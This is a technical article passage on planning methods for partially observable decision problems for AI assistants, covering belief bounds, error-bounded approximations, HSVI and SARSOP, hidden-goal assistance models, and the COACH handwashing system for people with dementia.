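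In the example with three states, $y$ must lie between the lowest and highest values of $c/d$, which are 0.5 and 0.778. Only the lines for states 2 and 3 cross in this range, at 0.611. Above 0.611, the order is 1, 3, 2 and the ratio is 0.763. This ratio lies between 0.611 and 0.778, so the search ends. Below 0.611, the order is 1, 2, 3, the same as the simple order, and the ratio is 0.714. This order is wrong because its ratio lies outside the interval from 0.5 to 0.611.

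Sorting the states in every interval takes polynomial time. The small office example has five levels, three actions, five observations and four later steps, so the planner does at most 300 of these maximisations, each with at most 11 intervals.

#### Using the limits

The planner makes two passes. It first works forward from the starting beliefs and calculates the limits for each step from those of the step before. Then it works backward from the deadline as usual, but adds the limits for the current step to every linear program:

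$$b_t^{\min}(s) \le b(s) \le b_t^{\max}(s)$$

With belief bounds, the planner keeps a plan only if it is best at some belief within those bounds. In the example with a user who rarely answers, leaving the task alone is best whenever the probability of being behind is below 0.3. If that probability can't exceed 0.25, the planner keeps one value vector instead of three.

The saving grows at the next backward step, because the number of combinations grows as a power of the number of surviving vectors. If the limits reduce ten vectors to five, a model with three actions and five observations produces 9,375 new combinations before pruning instead of 300,000.

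The limits don't make the policy any worse at the beliefs the assistant can reach. The forward pass includes every belief that could follow from an allowed one, so the backward pass always has a best plan for the assistant's next belief. The limits may also allow some beliefs that can't occur, because they restrict each state's probability separately. These extra beliefs make planning slower than necessary but don't affect the quality of the policy.

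### Dynamic disjunctive beliefs: separate limits for each observation

Dynamic beliefs use one pair of limits per state at each step, wide enough to cover every action and observation. This can lose most of the information from the forward pass. In the example with a starting probability of at most 0.1 on 25%, the assistant's possible beliefs at step 2 depend on the reading it gets after waiting.

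| Reading at step 2 | Probability of 0% | Probability of 25% | Probability of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.474 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.526 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.909 to 1 | 0 to 0.091 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Merged limits | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

For any one reading, the assistant's belief is either fixed or confined to a narrow range. After a reading of 50%, the probability that the task is really at 50% is at most 0.091. A reading of 75% can come only from a task at 50%, so that probability becomes 1. The chance of getting this reading is at most 2.5%, but it raises the merged upper limit for 50% to 1. The merged limits for 0% and 25% also run from 0 to 1, so merging makes the limits useless.

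Asking a question, the action that most reduces the assistant's uncertainty, can have the same effect. If a user's reply gives the exact level and the assistant can tell the reply apart from silence, then for each possible level, some reply would make the assistant certain of it. The merged upper limit is then 1 for every possible level, so dynamic beliefs exclude nothing beyond what dynamic states already exclude.

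"Dynamic disjunctive beliefs", which Varakantham and colleagues introduced in their 2007 conference paper, avoid this by keeping a separate set of limits for each combination of action and observation. The planner prunes the value vectors within each set of limits, then keeps every vector that survived in at least one. It can't combine the sets into a single linear program, because all the constraints in a linear program must hold at once, and a belief has to satisfy only one of the sets.

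With three actions and five observations, there can be 15 sets of limits per step, so the planner may have to solve more linear programs at first. But each program covers a much smaller range of beliefs, and the planner keeps fewer vectors. In the table, the readings of 0% and 75% each leave a single possible belief, so each needs only one plan. The beliefs after the other two readings vary so little that one or two plans will often be enough.

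The thesis and the 2007 paper both print "max" in the formula for merging lower limits, which anyone implementing it needs to change to "min". A state's merged lower limit should be the lowest of its separate lower limits, and its merged upper limit should be the highest of its separate upper limits.

The printed formula, applied literally to the table, gives 50% progress a lower limit of 1, taken from the row for a reading of 75%. The planner would then prepare only for a task that has certainly reached 50%, although the chance of that is at most 5%. The formula is probably a misprint, because the thesis correctly uses a minimum when it first defines the lower limit. Keeping the limits separate avoids the merging step.

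### Where the bounds stop helping

To use belief bounds, the planner must be given a set of possible starting beliefs, which can contain more than one belief. In the example, it was enough to know that there was at most a 10% chance that the user had already begun. If the assistant's starting belief falls outside the set, the planner may have discarded the plan the assistant needs, and the guarantee that nothing is lost no longer holds.

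A wrong assumption about progress causes a similar problem. Suppose a user finds an old draft and progress jumps from 0 to 100% in one step, which the model treats as impossible. At step 2, the planner has no value for a finished task, and the assistant may get a reading of 100%, for which the belief update would divide by zero. The designers can avoid this by giving every jump a small probability. Every higher level is then possible at step 2, so dynamic states leave out almost nothing and the more cautious model is slower to solve. Separate limits for each observation may recover some of the lost speed.

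Dynamic states don't help when every state can follow every other. Limits on probabilities may still exclude some beliefs, but often not many. In the earlier availability example, a busy user becomes available with probability 0.3 in each step, and an available user becomes busy with probability 0.2. After one step without a new observation, the assistant's probability that the user is available lies between 0.3 and 0.8, whatever it believed before.

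Belief bounds save little work once the assistant asks a question. If an available user answers 80% of the time and a busy one 20% of the time, an answer can raise the probability that the user is available to 0.94, and silence can lower it to 0.10. The planner then has to cover almost the whole range. Setting separate limits for waiting, an answer and silence doesn't help here, because the three ranges overlap and leave no gaps.

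Varakantham applied these techniques only to problems with a finite horizon and left longer-running problems to future work. Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Restricted Value Iteration*, use a related idea that also works without a deadline. They consider every belief that the assistant could hold after one action and observation, whatever it believed before, and show that planning for these beliefs alone is enough to find near-optimal policies. They also give a condition for checking in advance whether this set is smaller than the set of all beliefs.

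Their method doesn't need a starting belief, but it can't take advantage of one either. In the two-step example, the user's state never changes, so an assistant that starts out certain stays certain. Any belief could then follow from some earlier belief, and the planner can't exclude any of them. It can exclude beliefs only if the designers limit the starting belief. For example, if the probability that the user is behind starts between 0.1 and 0.2, any single sign leaves it between 0.05 and 0.37. Reassigning at the last step is worthwhile only above 0.5, so the planner could drop that option for an assistant that has only waited, but not for one that may have had an answer from the user.

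## How much time do belief bounds save, and what is guaranteed?

Belief bounds were first tested in 2005 on meeting rescheduling, which Electric Elves had handled with an MDP. Varakantham and colleagues added the bounds to two exact planners, incremental pruning and its region-based variant. They reported that the method with dynamic states was at least ten times faster than either exact planner on four versions of the meeting problem, each with a limit of 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours).

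The task management problem was much harder. Varakantham's thesis reports tests on ten versions of it, again with a limit of 20,000 seconds. Neither exact planner finished any of the ten. Incremental pruning also ran out of time, whether it used dynamic states, dynamic beliefs or dynamic disjunctive beliefs. Varakantham had to also give up a little quality to get policies for these problems.

### Expected value approximation

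An exact planner keeps every value vector that is best at some belief, even if it wins by a millionth of a point. Expected value approximation, which Varakantham and colleagues introduced in their 2007 conference paper, ignores such small wins. It keeps a new vector only if some candidate beats all the vectors already kept by at least $\varepsilon$ at some belief. In the linear program that tests a candidate $w$ against the kept set $U$, one constraint changes:

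$$b \cdot (w-u) \ge d + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } u \in U$$

If the largest possible $d$ is negative, the planner discards the candidate. Otherwise it takes the belief that gives the largest $d$ and keeps whichever remaining vector is best there.

The approximation also starts with a smaller set of vectors. Incremental pruning starts with the best vector for each state, as if the assistant could be certain of that state, whereas the approximation starts with only the vector that is best in the most states, breaking ties at random.

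In the two-step example with a responsive user, four plans were each best at some belief. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the planner starts with "wait, then leave the task alone", and the candidate is "ask, and reassign unless the answer is 'on track'".

1. The candidate's largest advantage over the first plan is 4.5, when the user is certainly behind. The best plan at that belief is to reassign at once, so the planner keeps that one.
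2. Against both kept plans, the candidate's largest advantage is 0.9, at a belief of 0.4. The best plan there is "ask, and reassign only if the answer is 'behind'", so the planner keeps that too.
3. Against all three, the candidate's largest advantage is 0.17, at a belief of about 0.58. This is below 0.2, so the planner discards it.

The assistant now has three plans instead of four and loses at most 0.17 at any belief. In a model with three actions and five observations, going from four vectors to three reduces the number of combinations at the next backward step from 3,072 to 729.

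### The total error

Each pruning can lose up to $\varepsilon$, and the planner prunes many times. With $|\Omega|$ possible observations, the losses in one backward step come from three places:

- The planner prunes the pieces for each observation, which makes $|\Omega|$ prunings.
- It adds the pieces together one observation at a time and prunes after each addition, which makes $|\Omega|-1$ more.
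- It prunes the combined set for all the actions once.

The loss from one step is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon|\Omega| + \varepsilon(|\Omega|-1) + \varepsilon = 2\varepsilon|\Omega|$$

The step also inherits the losses from the steps after it. The value of a plan includes an average over the values that follow each observation. If none of those values is more than 0.1 too low, their average isn't either. The inherited loss therefore carries over without growing, and over a horizon of $T$ steps the total is at most

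$$2\varepsilon|\Omega|T$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five observations and five steps, the limit is 0.5, which is slightly higher than necessary. At the last step a plan is a single action, so the planner prunes only between actions and can lose at most 0.01. This lowers the limit to 0.41.

Designers can also use the formula to choose $\varepsilon$ for a given error limit. To lose no more than 0.1 in this example, they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.002. Varakantham and colleagues point out that the method can meet any error limit this way. However, the formula doesn't limit planning time, and as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the method reverts to the exact planner that didn't finish.

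An error of 0.5 would be large in the two-step example, where it equals the whole penalty for interrupting the user. At a belief of 0.2, asking is better than waiting by only 0.3, so a planner with an error limit of 0.5 could make the assistant wait. Varakantham doesn't give the rewards for the ten task management problems alongside the results, so it is hard to judge how much the same limit matters there.

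### What the combination achieved

Varakantham combined the approximation with each kind of belief bound and tested $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Disjunctive beliefs were clearly the fastest at all three settings. On problem 8, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, planning with them was 66.9 times faster than with dynamic states. The thesis also gives a speedup of 33.4 without naming the comparison, which can only be with dynamic beliefs.

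Judging by the two figures, dynamic beliefs were only about twice as fast as dynamic states on this problem. Most of the gain came from keeping the limits for different observations separate. This fits the earlier example, where merging the limits made them useless.

On problem 8, planning with disjunctive beliefs took less than 100 seconds, while the approximation without belief bounds had not finished after 20,000 seconds. If both runs used the same $\varepsilon$, the disjunctive bounds made planning at least 200 times faster. This is only one of ten problems, and the text of the thesis gives no exact speedups for the other nine.

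In their 2007 conference paper, Varakantham and colleagues report that the approximation also produced a policy in time without belief bounds once they raised the error limit far enough. Disjunctive beliefs then gave an order-of-magnitude speedup over dynamic beliefs, including the time spent computing the bounds, without reducing quality further.

### Comparison with point-based planning

The main alternative was point-based value iteration, which picks a finite set of beliefs and, at each backward step, finds the best value vector for each one. It therefore never has more vectors than beliefs, and it needs no linear programs for pruning. At a belief outside the set, the assistant uses the vector with the highest value at that belief. If time remains, the planner adds more beliefs and continues.

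This is fast and often works well. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) reports good performance with very few beliefs, sometimes fewer than the number of states, on problems of around a thousand states. But the guarantee that comes with it is weak. The error is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and makes later rewards count less. The distance $\delta$ is the largest distance from a belief to the nearest belief in the set, where the distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each state. With two states, for example, beliefs that give the first state probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45 are 0.1 apart, because the probability of each state differs by 0.05.

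Suppose the rewards run from −10 to 0, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and $\delta$ is 0.1. The formula then gives an error limit of 400. But the discounted sum of rewards always lies between −200 and 0, so this limit is too loose to be informative. To lower it to 1, the planner would need a set of beliefs with a $\delta$ of 0.00025.

If the user's prohibition is represented as a reward of minus infinity, the formula's error limit is infinite however many beliefs the planner adds, so it guarantees nothing. With a finite penalty of 1,000 instead of 10, the limit is 100 times larger. Expected value approximation avoids this problem because its error limit doesn't depend on the rewards.

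This is a weakness of the formula, and the policy may still be good. If the rule concerns something the assistant can see, such as the date, designers can avoid the problem by removing the action on that day instead of penalising it.

Finding the distance $\delta$ is also slow, because the planner has to solve a nonlinear optimisation problem. On Hallway2, a standard test in which a robot navigates corridors, this took 143 seconds, about a quarter of the planning time. On Hallway2 and the smaller Hallway problem, Varakantham and colleagues found that the error limit stopped improving after about 30 beliefs and became impractical to compute at around 1,000.

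The limit probably stalled because the planner adds only beliefs reachable from its starting belief, whereas $\delta$ measures the distance to every belief. The formula therefore penalises the planner for having no plan for beliefs the assistant will never hold. Exact planners wasted time on those beliefs before the belief bounds excluded them.

Varakantham compared the two approximations on five problems without forbidden actions. The first two columns of results come from runs with the same error limit. In the last column, expected value approximation had as much time as point-based value iteration. Higher values are better.

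| Problem | Expected value approximation, same error limit | Point-based value iteration | Expected value approximation, same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.118 | 0.122 | 0.267 |
| Hallway2 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.08 |
| Scotland Yard | −0.377 | 0.073 | 0.214 |
| Tiger-Grid | −1.62 | −1.692 | −1.42 |
| Aircraft | 7.416 | 7.416 | 7.416 |

At the same error limit, point-based value iteration found slightly better policies for Hallway and Hallway2 and a much better one for Scotland Yard, a problem based on the board game. An error limit only covers the worst case, so a planner with a poor guarantee can easily find the better policy.

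However, expected value approximation was much faster. On Hallway it reached the same error limit 59.6 times faster, and it was still 27.3 times faster when it had to meet a limit half as large. Given equal time, it found better policies on four of the five problems. The thesis describes it as better on all five, but the table shows a tie on Aircraft.

The comparison gave point-based value iteration some advantages. The runtimes excluded the 143 seconds and similar computing times, and the planner used only its final set of beliefs instead of building it up in stages. But the thesis has no results for HSVI, another point-based method, which Varakantham and colleagues acknowledge was faster.

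### Did this make POMDP assistants practical?

The abstract of the 2005 paper by Varakantham and colleagues presents the speedups as helpful in "facilitating the deployment of POMDPs within agents assisting human users". The later results support this fairly well for the ten task management problems. Planning in under 100 seconds is fast enough for a task that lasts a week, and the assistant can follow the finished policy without planning again. In the hiring demonstration by Gupta and colleagues, three people and nine subtasks would need up to 27 such plans, which would take at most 45 minutes on one computer if each took under 100 seconds.

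The thesis doesn't list the sizes of the ten problems. These tests don't show that belief bounds would be enough for a model that also tracks availability, reliability, activity and three colleagues, with 1,200 combinations at each step. Availability is a particular concern because it can change quickly, so the bounds can exclude little.

The tests ran on a 2.8 GHz processor with 2 GB of memory. Any current laptop would be much faster, but on the Shuttle problem, even a computer 19 times faster would have planned only two more steps in the same time, because incremental pruning took about 19 times as long to plan nine steps as seven.

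The experiments also involved no users and measured only planning time and expected reward within the model. A policy within 0.5 of the model's optimum is that close in practice only if the probabilities and penalties are right, and the planner takes both as given.

### Limits on value instead of belief

A belief bound limits the probability that the assistant could assign to a state, so the planner can skip beliefs outside that limit. Much of the later progress came instead from value bounds, which limit how much reward the best policy could earn from a given belief.

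In the two-step example, the assistant has a belief of 0.4. Reassigning at once is worth −4, so the best policy is worth at least that much. If the assistant could see the state from the next step on, it could get −2, so the best policy can't be worth more than that. The planner uses these two value bounds to judge how much it could still gain by searching further. The true value, −2.9, lies between them.

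*Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2012; first presented in 2005) describes heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a planner that works by closing this gap. HSVI starts from a known belief and repeats the following steps.

1. It chooses the action with the highest upper limit.
2. It chooses the observation that contributes most to the gap between the limits, taking into account how likely the observation is.
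3. It continues from the resulting belief in the same way until the gap there is small enough. The permitted gap grows with depth, because discounting makes later errors count less.
4. It goes back along the path and tightens both limits at every belief it visited.

The search ends when the gap at the starting belief is at most $\varepsilon$. The policy is then guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best from that belief.

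This guarantee answers part of the criticism of point-based methods. Varakantham and colleagues argue that HSVI has the same drawbacks as point-based value iteration, but HSVI's stopping rule uses the measured gap instead of the formula with $R_{\min}$. To set its initial lower bound, HSVI calculates the value of repeating each action forever and always getting that action's worst reward, then takes the highest result. This bound stays finite as long as waiting is never forbidden, even if reassigning sometimes has a reward of minus infinity.

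The thesis also objects, correctly, that HSVI's guarantee covers only one starting belief, while belief bounds can cover a whole set. An assistant that plans afresh for each task has a known starting belief, so HSVI's guarantee may be enough. A company that wanted to compute a policy once and install it for thousands of users would need a guarantee that covers the whole set.

HSVI could also handle much larger models. *Exploiting Structure to Efficiently Solve Large Scale Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart, 2005) put the limit of existing methods at about 10,000 states. The improved version of HSVI found policies for a problem with more than 100,000 states, in which a rover decides which rocks to sample. On a smaller version of the problem, it took about six seconds to beat a result that had taken the original HSVI over 10,000 seconds. After allowing for a faster computer,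 Smith and Simmons count this as a speedup of more than 300 times.

Part of the improvement came from an idea close to dynamic states. When HSVI computes a value vector for a belief, it fills in only the entries for states with nonzero probability in that belief. It doesn't use the vector at beliefs that need a missing entry. This made updates of the lower limit about five times faster on the Tag problem, where a robot chases an opponent it can't always see.

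### SARSOP and planning during the task

SARSOP, a later planner of the same family, narrows the search further. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* that it looks for beliefs similar to those an optimal policy would lead to, whereas belief bounds include every belief that could follow from any action, even a foolish one. If the best policy never reassigns a task on the first day, SARSOP can spend very little time on the beliefs that would follow such a reassignment.

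Online planners such as POMCP and DESPOT build a search tree from the assistant's current belief, choose the next action, and plan again after the next observation, rather than preparing a complete policy in advance. This suits an office assistant that decides once a day, because it has hours to prepare for each decision and needs no plan for beliefs it never reaches. An unexpected starting belief also does less harm, because the search starts from that belief.

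The disadvantage is a weaker guarantee. According to Krale and colleagues, such planners often give a statistical lower limit on a policy's value but typically no upper limit. Designers then know roughly how well the assistant will do, but not how much better it could do. Recent work also derives firm limits for online planners by examining only some of the possible states and observations. These limits can be computed quickly enough to use during planning, although Krale and colleagues say they are typically looser than their own.

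### Tighter upper limits in 2025

A good upper limit is hard to find because it has to hold for every policy. The usual method is to assume the assistant has more information than it will have, then calculate the reward it could get. Krale and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player guesses which of two equally likely states is the true one, and a correct guess gives a reward of 1. The player can also wait, which reveals nothing and switches the state with probability 0.2. The best policy is to guess at once, for an expected reward of 0.5.

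With a discount factor of 0.95, a player who could see the state after waiting would earn 0.95, which is an upper bound on the true value. HSVI and SARSOP normally start from a tighter bound, calculated as if the player saw the state one step late. The player then knows the state before the wait, is right 80% of the time, and earns 0.76. Krale and colleagues extend the delay to two steps, which lowers the bound to 0.61. A longer delay brings the bound closer to the true value but takes more computation.

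The experiment compared the new limit with the usual one as starting points for SARSOP. For the larger problems, which SARSOP didn't solve within an hour, the table gives the remaining gap between the upper and lower limits as a percentage of the lower one.

| Problem | States | Measure | One-step delay | Two-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance, two components | 16 | Time to solve | 612 s | 101 s |
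| Aloha | 90 | Time to solve | 45 s | 40 s |
| Hallway2 | 92 | Gap after one hour | 156% | 135% |
| Tag | 842 | Gap after one hour | 41% | 37% |
| Rock sampling | 12,545 | Gap after one hour | 14% | 15% |

The maintenance problem is the closest to an assistant that asks questions. The operator learns nothing about the components unless it pays to measure them, and a measurement reveals the exact state. On this problem, the tighter limit made planning six times faster. Elsewhere the gains were small, and on the rock problem the result was slightly worse.

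The table also shows that the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. Hallway2 has 92 states, yet after an hour SARSOP's policy for it could still have been close to the best or worth less than half as much. SARSOP's policies were still much better than those in the 2007 thesis. It found one worth at least 1.00 on Hallway and one worth 2.28 on Tiger-Grid, compared with 0.267 and −1.42 in the thesis. The comparison is rough because the tests used different starting beliefs.

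### What became of reachability

Planning only for beliefs the assistant could come to hold is still in use, and it was never exclusive to belief bounds. *A fast point-based algorithm for POMDPs* gives it as a motivation for approximate methods in general. HSVI and SARSOP apply it by stepping forward from the starting belief and visiting reachable beliefs one at a time, so they don't need the Lagrangian calculation that finds the highest possible probability of each state.

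Krale and colleagues also use reachability for their value bounds. Their two-step bound is based on the beliefs that an assistant could hold one step after knowing the state for certain. Every later belief is a weighted average of these one-step beliefs, which are finite in number. The small maintenance problem has 61 of them, and Hallway2 has about 3,400.

The difference between possible and likely beliefs, which motivated the move from dynamic states to dynamic beliefs, has been harder to handle. Smith and Simmons met a similar problem when they analyzed how closely a planner should space its beliefs. They could prove their result only by treating every possible change of belief alike, however improbable. This hurt performance in practice, and HSVI itself prioritizes likely observations.

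Neither Smith and Simmons nor Krale and colleagues tested their planners on the task management problems, so their results don't show whether disjunctive belief bounds would still save time there, or whether heuristic search would solve the same problems in seconds without them.

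## What if the hidden state is the user's goal or awareness?

In the earlier examples, the user's goal was known, and the hidden state was how far the work had got or whether the user would answer. The goal itself can also be hidden. When someone opens a file dialog, for example, the assistant could jump straight to the right folder if it could tell which one the user wanted. It can observe everything on the screen but not the user's intention. Each click makes some folders more likely than others, so the user gradually reveals the destination without being asked.

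### Inferring a goal from clicks

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, call this kind of problem a hidden-goal MDP. It has these parts:

- World states, $S$, which the assistant sees completely.
- A finite set of goals, $G$. The user picks one at the start and keeps it until the task ends.
- Two sets of actions, one for the user and one for the assistant. The assistant's set normally includes doing nothing.
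- The user's policy, $\pi(a \mid s,g)$, which is the probability that a user with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The user need not act optimally.
- Transition probabilities and rewards, which may depend on the goal, and starting probabilities for the states and goals.

The user and the assistant take turns, and every reward counts from the user's point of view. A hidden-goal MDP is a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden, so the belief is one probability per goal. When the user takes action $a$ in state $s$, the new belief is

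$$P'(g) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s,g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{h} \pi(a \mid s,h)\,P(h)}$$

Suppose a disk has two top-level folders, Clients and Personal. Clients contains Invoices and Contracts, and Personal contains Taxes. Users open the correct top-level folder with probability 0.88, and this user opens Clients.

| Destination | Probability before the click | Chance of opening Clients | Product | Probability after the click |
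|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.264 | 0.53 |
| Contracts | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.176 | 0.35 |
| Taxes | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.12 |

Taxes falls from the most likely destination to the least likely. The click doesn't help the assistant tell whether the user wants Invoices or Contracts, since both are inside Clients. The next click will probably show which one it is, but by then the user will have arrived and won't need help.

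If the assistant now jumps to Invoices, it saves one click when it is right and adds one when it is wrong, because the user has to go back. The expected saving is 0.53 − 0.47, or 0.06 clicks. Even slight annoyance at landing in the wrong folder would make doing nothing better.

### Why the best help is hard to compute

If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP. A hidden-goal MDP is therefore a collection of MDPs, one per goal, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is in. This looks much easier than a general POMDP, because the assistant can observe everything except the goal, and the goal never changes.

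When the hidden state is the user's goal, planning is no easier in the worst case than in a general POMDP. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy can reach a given expected reward within a short horizon is PSPACE-complete in this hidden-goal model, as it is in general POMDPs. This is true even if each action has only one possible outcome. That restriction reduces the general problem to NP-complete, but it doesn't help in the hidden-goal model because the user's own behaviour can supply the randomness.

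The proof uses a game in which the user and the assistant take turns setting switches on or off, and the user tosses a coin to set each of theirs. Before play starts, the user secretly draws a condition at random from a known list, such as "switch 1 or switch 2 is on". The assistant earns a reward of 1 if that condition holds at the end. To be sure of the reward, the assistant must satisfy every condition on the list, however the coins fall.

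With two switches and the conditions "at least one is on" and "at least one is off", the assistant only has to set its switch to the opposite of the user's. With hundreds of switches and conditions, the game becomes a standard PSPACE-complete problem in logic.

Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones. The user's moves reveal practically nothing about the goal until the end, when it is too late to help. Someone looking for their tax records doesn't choose folders at random, so their choices give the assistant some evidence of what they want.

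### When a wrong offer costs nothing

Fern and colleagues define a narrower model, the helper-action MDP, to find cases with better guarantees. For every action the user can take, the assistant has a matching helper action, such as opening a door the user is about to reach. If the user takes the matching action, the assistant earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, there is no penalty, and the task continues as if the assistant had done nothing. Fern and colleagues also assume that users can reach their goals alone and always accept an offer that suits their goal.

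Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if chance events can occur in the world. However, a simple rule that uses no lookahead comes with a strong guarantee. The assistant discards every goal that the user's actions have ruled out, then offers the action that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their original probabilities.

The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with an assistant that knows the goal. The user would accept every offer from such an assistant, so here the regret equals the number of rejected offers. Fern and colleagues prove that the rule's expected regret is at most the entropy of the goal distribution:

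$$H = -\sum_g P(g)\,\log_2 P(g)$$

Entropy measures how uncertain the assistant is at the start. The proof tracks the total probability of the goals that remain after the user rejects an offer.

- If the offer suited at least half of the remaining probability, the rejection rules out all of those goals, because a user with any of them would have accepted. At most half remains.
- If the offer suited less than half, so does the action that the user took instead, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable one. Only goals that suit the user's action remain, so again less than half is left.

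Each rejection therefore at least halves the total probability of the remaining goals. After $n$ rejections, that total is at most $2^{-n}$ and still includes the probability of the true goal $g$. So $P(g) \le 2^{-n}$, and $n$ is at most $\log_2(1/P(g))$. Averaging this limit over all goals gives the entropy.

If the three folders have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.49, so the assistant makes fewer than 1.5 rejected offers on average, however many levels the folder tree has. An assistant that doesn't know the probabilities can treat all goals as equally likely, and will then get at most $\log_2 |G|$ rejections. With 226 folders, it gets at most seven. Fern and colleagues also show that this limit can't be improved much in general, because in some models every policy has an expected regret of at least half of $\log_2 |G|$.

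If each goal has only one suitable action in every state, the rule is optimal. In that case, the user's next action doesn't depend on the offer, so the assistant gains nothing by giving up an offer now to make a better one later.

The halving argument assumes that users never take an unsuitable action. In the folder example, 12% of users looking for Taxes open Clients first. An assistant that treated this click as proof that the user didn't want Taxes would rule out the true goal. If it kept Taxes as a possibility, a rejection would no longer be certain to halve the remaining probability.

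The guarantee also stops being useful when a wrong action does harm. Suppose the assistant files documents by itself, and a wrong filing is worth −20 to the user while a correct one is worth +1. Each mistake then loses 21 compared with an assistant that knows the goal, and the limit on the expected loss rises from 1.49 to about 31. An assistant that did nothing would lose at most 2 in a folder tree with two levels. The rule acts at every step, however unsure it is, so the assistant should instead use one that acts only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

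The loss can be even larger if the mistake changes what the user can do next. If the assistant deletes a file, for example, the user can't simply continue as before, so the number of rejected offers no longer measures the damage.

### Starting from a nearly rational user

The assistant needs the user's policy to interpret the clicks. It could learn the policy by counting how often the user makes each choice for each goal, since it finds out the goal whenever the user reaches it. But it would need many examples of each choice for each goal and would be of little use in the meantime.

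Fern and colleagues instead start from the assumption that users are close to rational. They solve the user's task without an assistant, which gives a value $Q(a,s,g)$ for taking action $a$ and then following the best route to $g$. The starting estimate of the policy is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s,g) = \frac{e^{K Q(a,s,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{K Q(a',s,g)}}$$

In the folder example, the user needs two clicks after choosing correctly and four after choosing wrongly, because they have to go back, so the two values are −2 and −4. With $K = 1$, the formula gives the correct choice a probability of 0.88, the figure used above. Raising $K$ to 3 increases that probability to 0.998. $K$ works like the adviser's reliability in Asmar and Kochenderfer's formula for advice.

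The assistant treats this estimate as if it came from, say, ten earlier observations. If a user looking for Taxes then opens Clients first five times out of five, the estimated chance of that choice rises from 0.12 to 6.2 / 15, or about 0.41. The assistant can therefore help from the first day and still learn a particular user's habits, such as which of two equally short routes they prefer.

However, the designers have to list the possible goals in advance. If someone is looking for a folder that isn't on the list, the assistant will interpret their clicks as a slightly erratic search for a listed folder. The model also assumes that users ignore the assistant when choosing their actions, whereas in an assistance game users may act to show the assistant what they want.

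### Doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues tested the approach in two computer games with 12 graduate students in computer science. In the doorman game, players crossed a grid of 49 cells to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door before each move. The assistant didn't know what they had been told to fetch, but could open one door before each of their moves.

In the kitchen game, players cooked one of eight dishes from ingredients on two shelves. The assistant could fetch ingredients, mix and heat them, and take several actions in a row. The researchers did not let it pour, because pouring can't be undone.

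The assistants used the QMDP shortcut, choosing each action as if the user's goal would be known after the next step. Some versions estimated an action's value by simulating the user finishing the task alone afterwards ("rollouts" in the table).

| Game and method | Actions needed without help | Actions by assisted players | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman, with rollouts | 750 | 339 | 55% |
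| Doorman, without rollouts | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen, with rollouts | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen, without rollouts | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

The researchers estimated how many actions players would need without help by assuming a perfect player. Real players would probably have needed more, so the true savings may be larger, but the study had no control group to measure them. In the doorman game, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

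In the kitchen, the version without rollouts tended to wait until one dish was much more likely than the others. The version with rollouts acted sooner and saved more. This suggests that an assistant should act early when mistakes are easy to undo, but the games provide little evidence about mistakes that are hard to undo.

Planning further ahead made only a small difference. With simulated players in the doorman game, looking three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but the time per decision rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. Planning further ahead brought no significant gain in the kitchen.

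The third test used records from Task Tracer, a project whose software suggested folders to people opening or saving files. The file dialog started in the first suggested folder and offered two others one click away. The existing program made its suggestions once, choosing only from folders the person had used before and the folders containing those. Fern and colleagues updated the suggestions after every click and gave all 226 folders some probability. The table shows the average number of clicks over 810 requests.

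| Folders considered | Suggestions made once | Suggestions updated after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Previously used folders and their parents | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The standard Windows dialog had needed 2.6 clicks in an earlier comparison. About 90% of the total improvement therefore came from the existing program, which was not a POMDP. The hidden-goal model saved about one more click every seven requests.

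The study used real requests but simulated the user's clicks. The simulated user accepted any suggestion that shortened the route and otherwise took the best route. Real people may overlook a useful suggestion, and reading three suggestions takes attention that a count of clicks doesn't measure. The study also did not include asking the user questions, although Fern and colleagues expect a small amount of lookahead to be enough to handle them.

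### When the user has lost track

People sometimes need help with a goal that is clear to everyone else. Someone with dementia may stand at a sink with wet hands and not remember what comes next. COACH, a system developed in Toronto, uses a camera above the sink to guide people through washing their hands, so that a caregiver doesn't have to stand beside them and prompt them.

Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, describe the POMDP behind the third version. The hidden state includes:

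- Progress, such as whether the hands are dirty, soapy or clean, and whether the water is running.
- Awareness, meaning whether the person knows what they are doing. This can change within a single wash.
- Responsiveness, meaning which kind of prompt the person will follow, if any. This can change from day to day.
- The overall level of dementia, which the model treats as fixed for the eight weeks of the trial.

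COACH can wait, prompt the person or call a caregiver. Its prompts range from a short spoken instruction to a more detailed one with a video. Detailed prompts make people feel less independent, so the reward function penalises them more than simple ones. It penalises a prompt more heavily if the person is aware, and a call to the caregiver if the person is aware or responsive.

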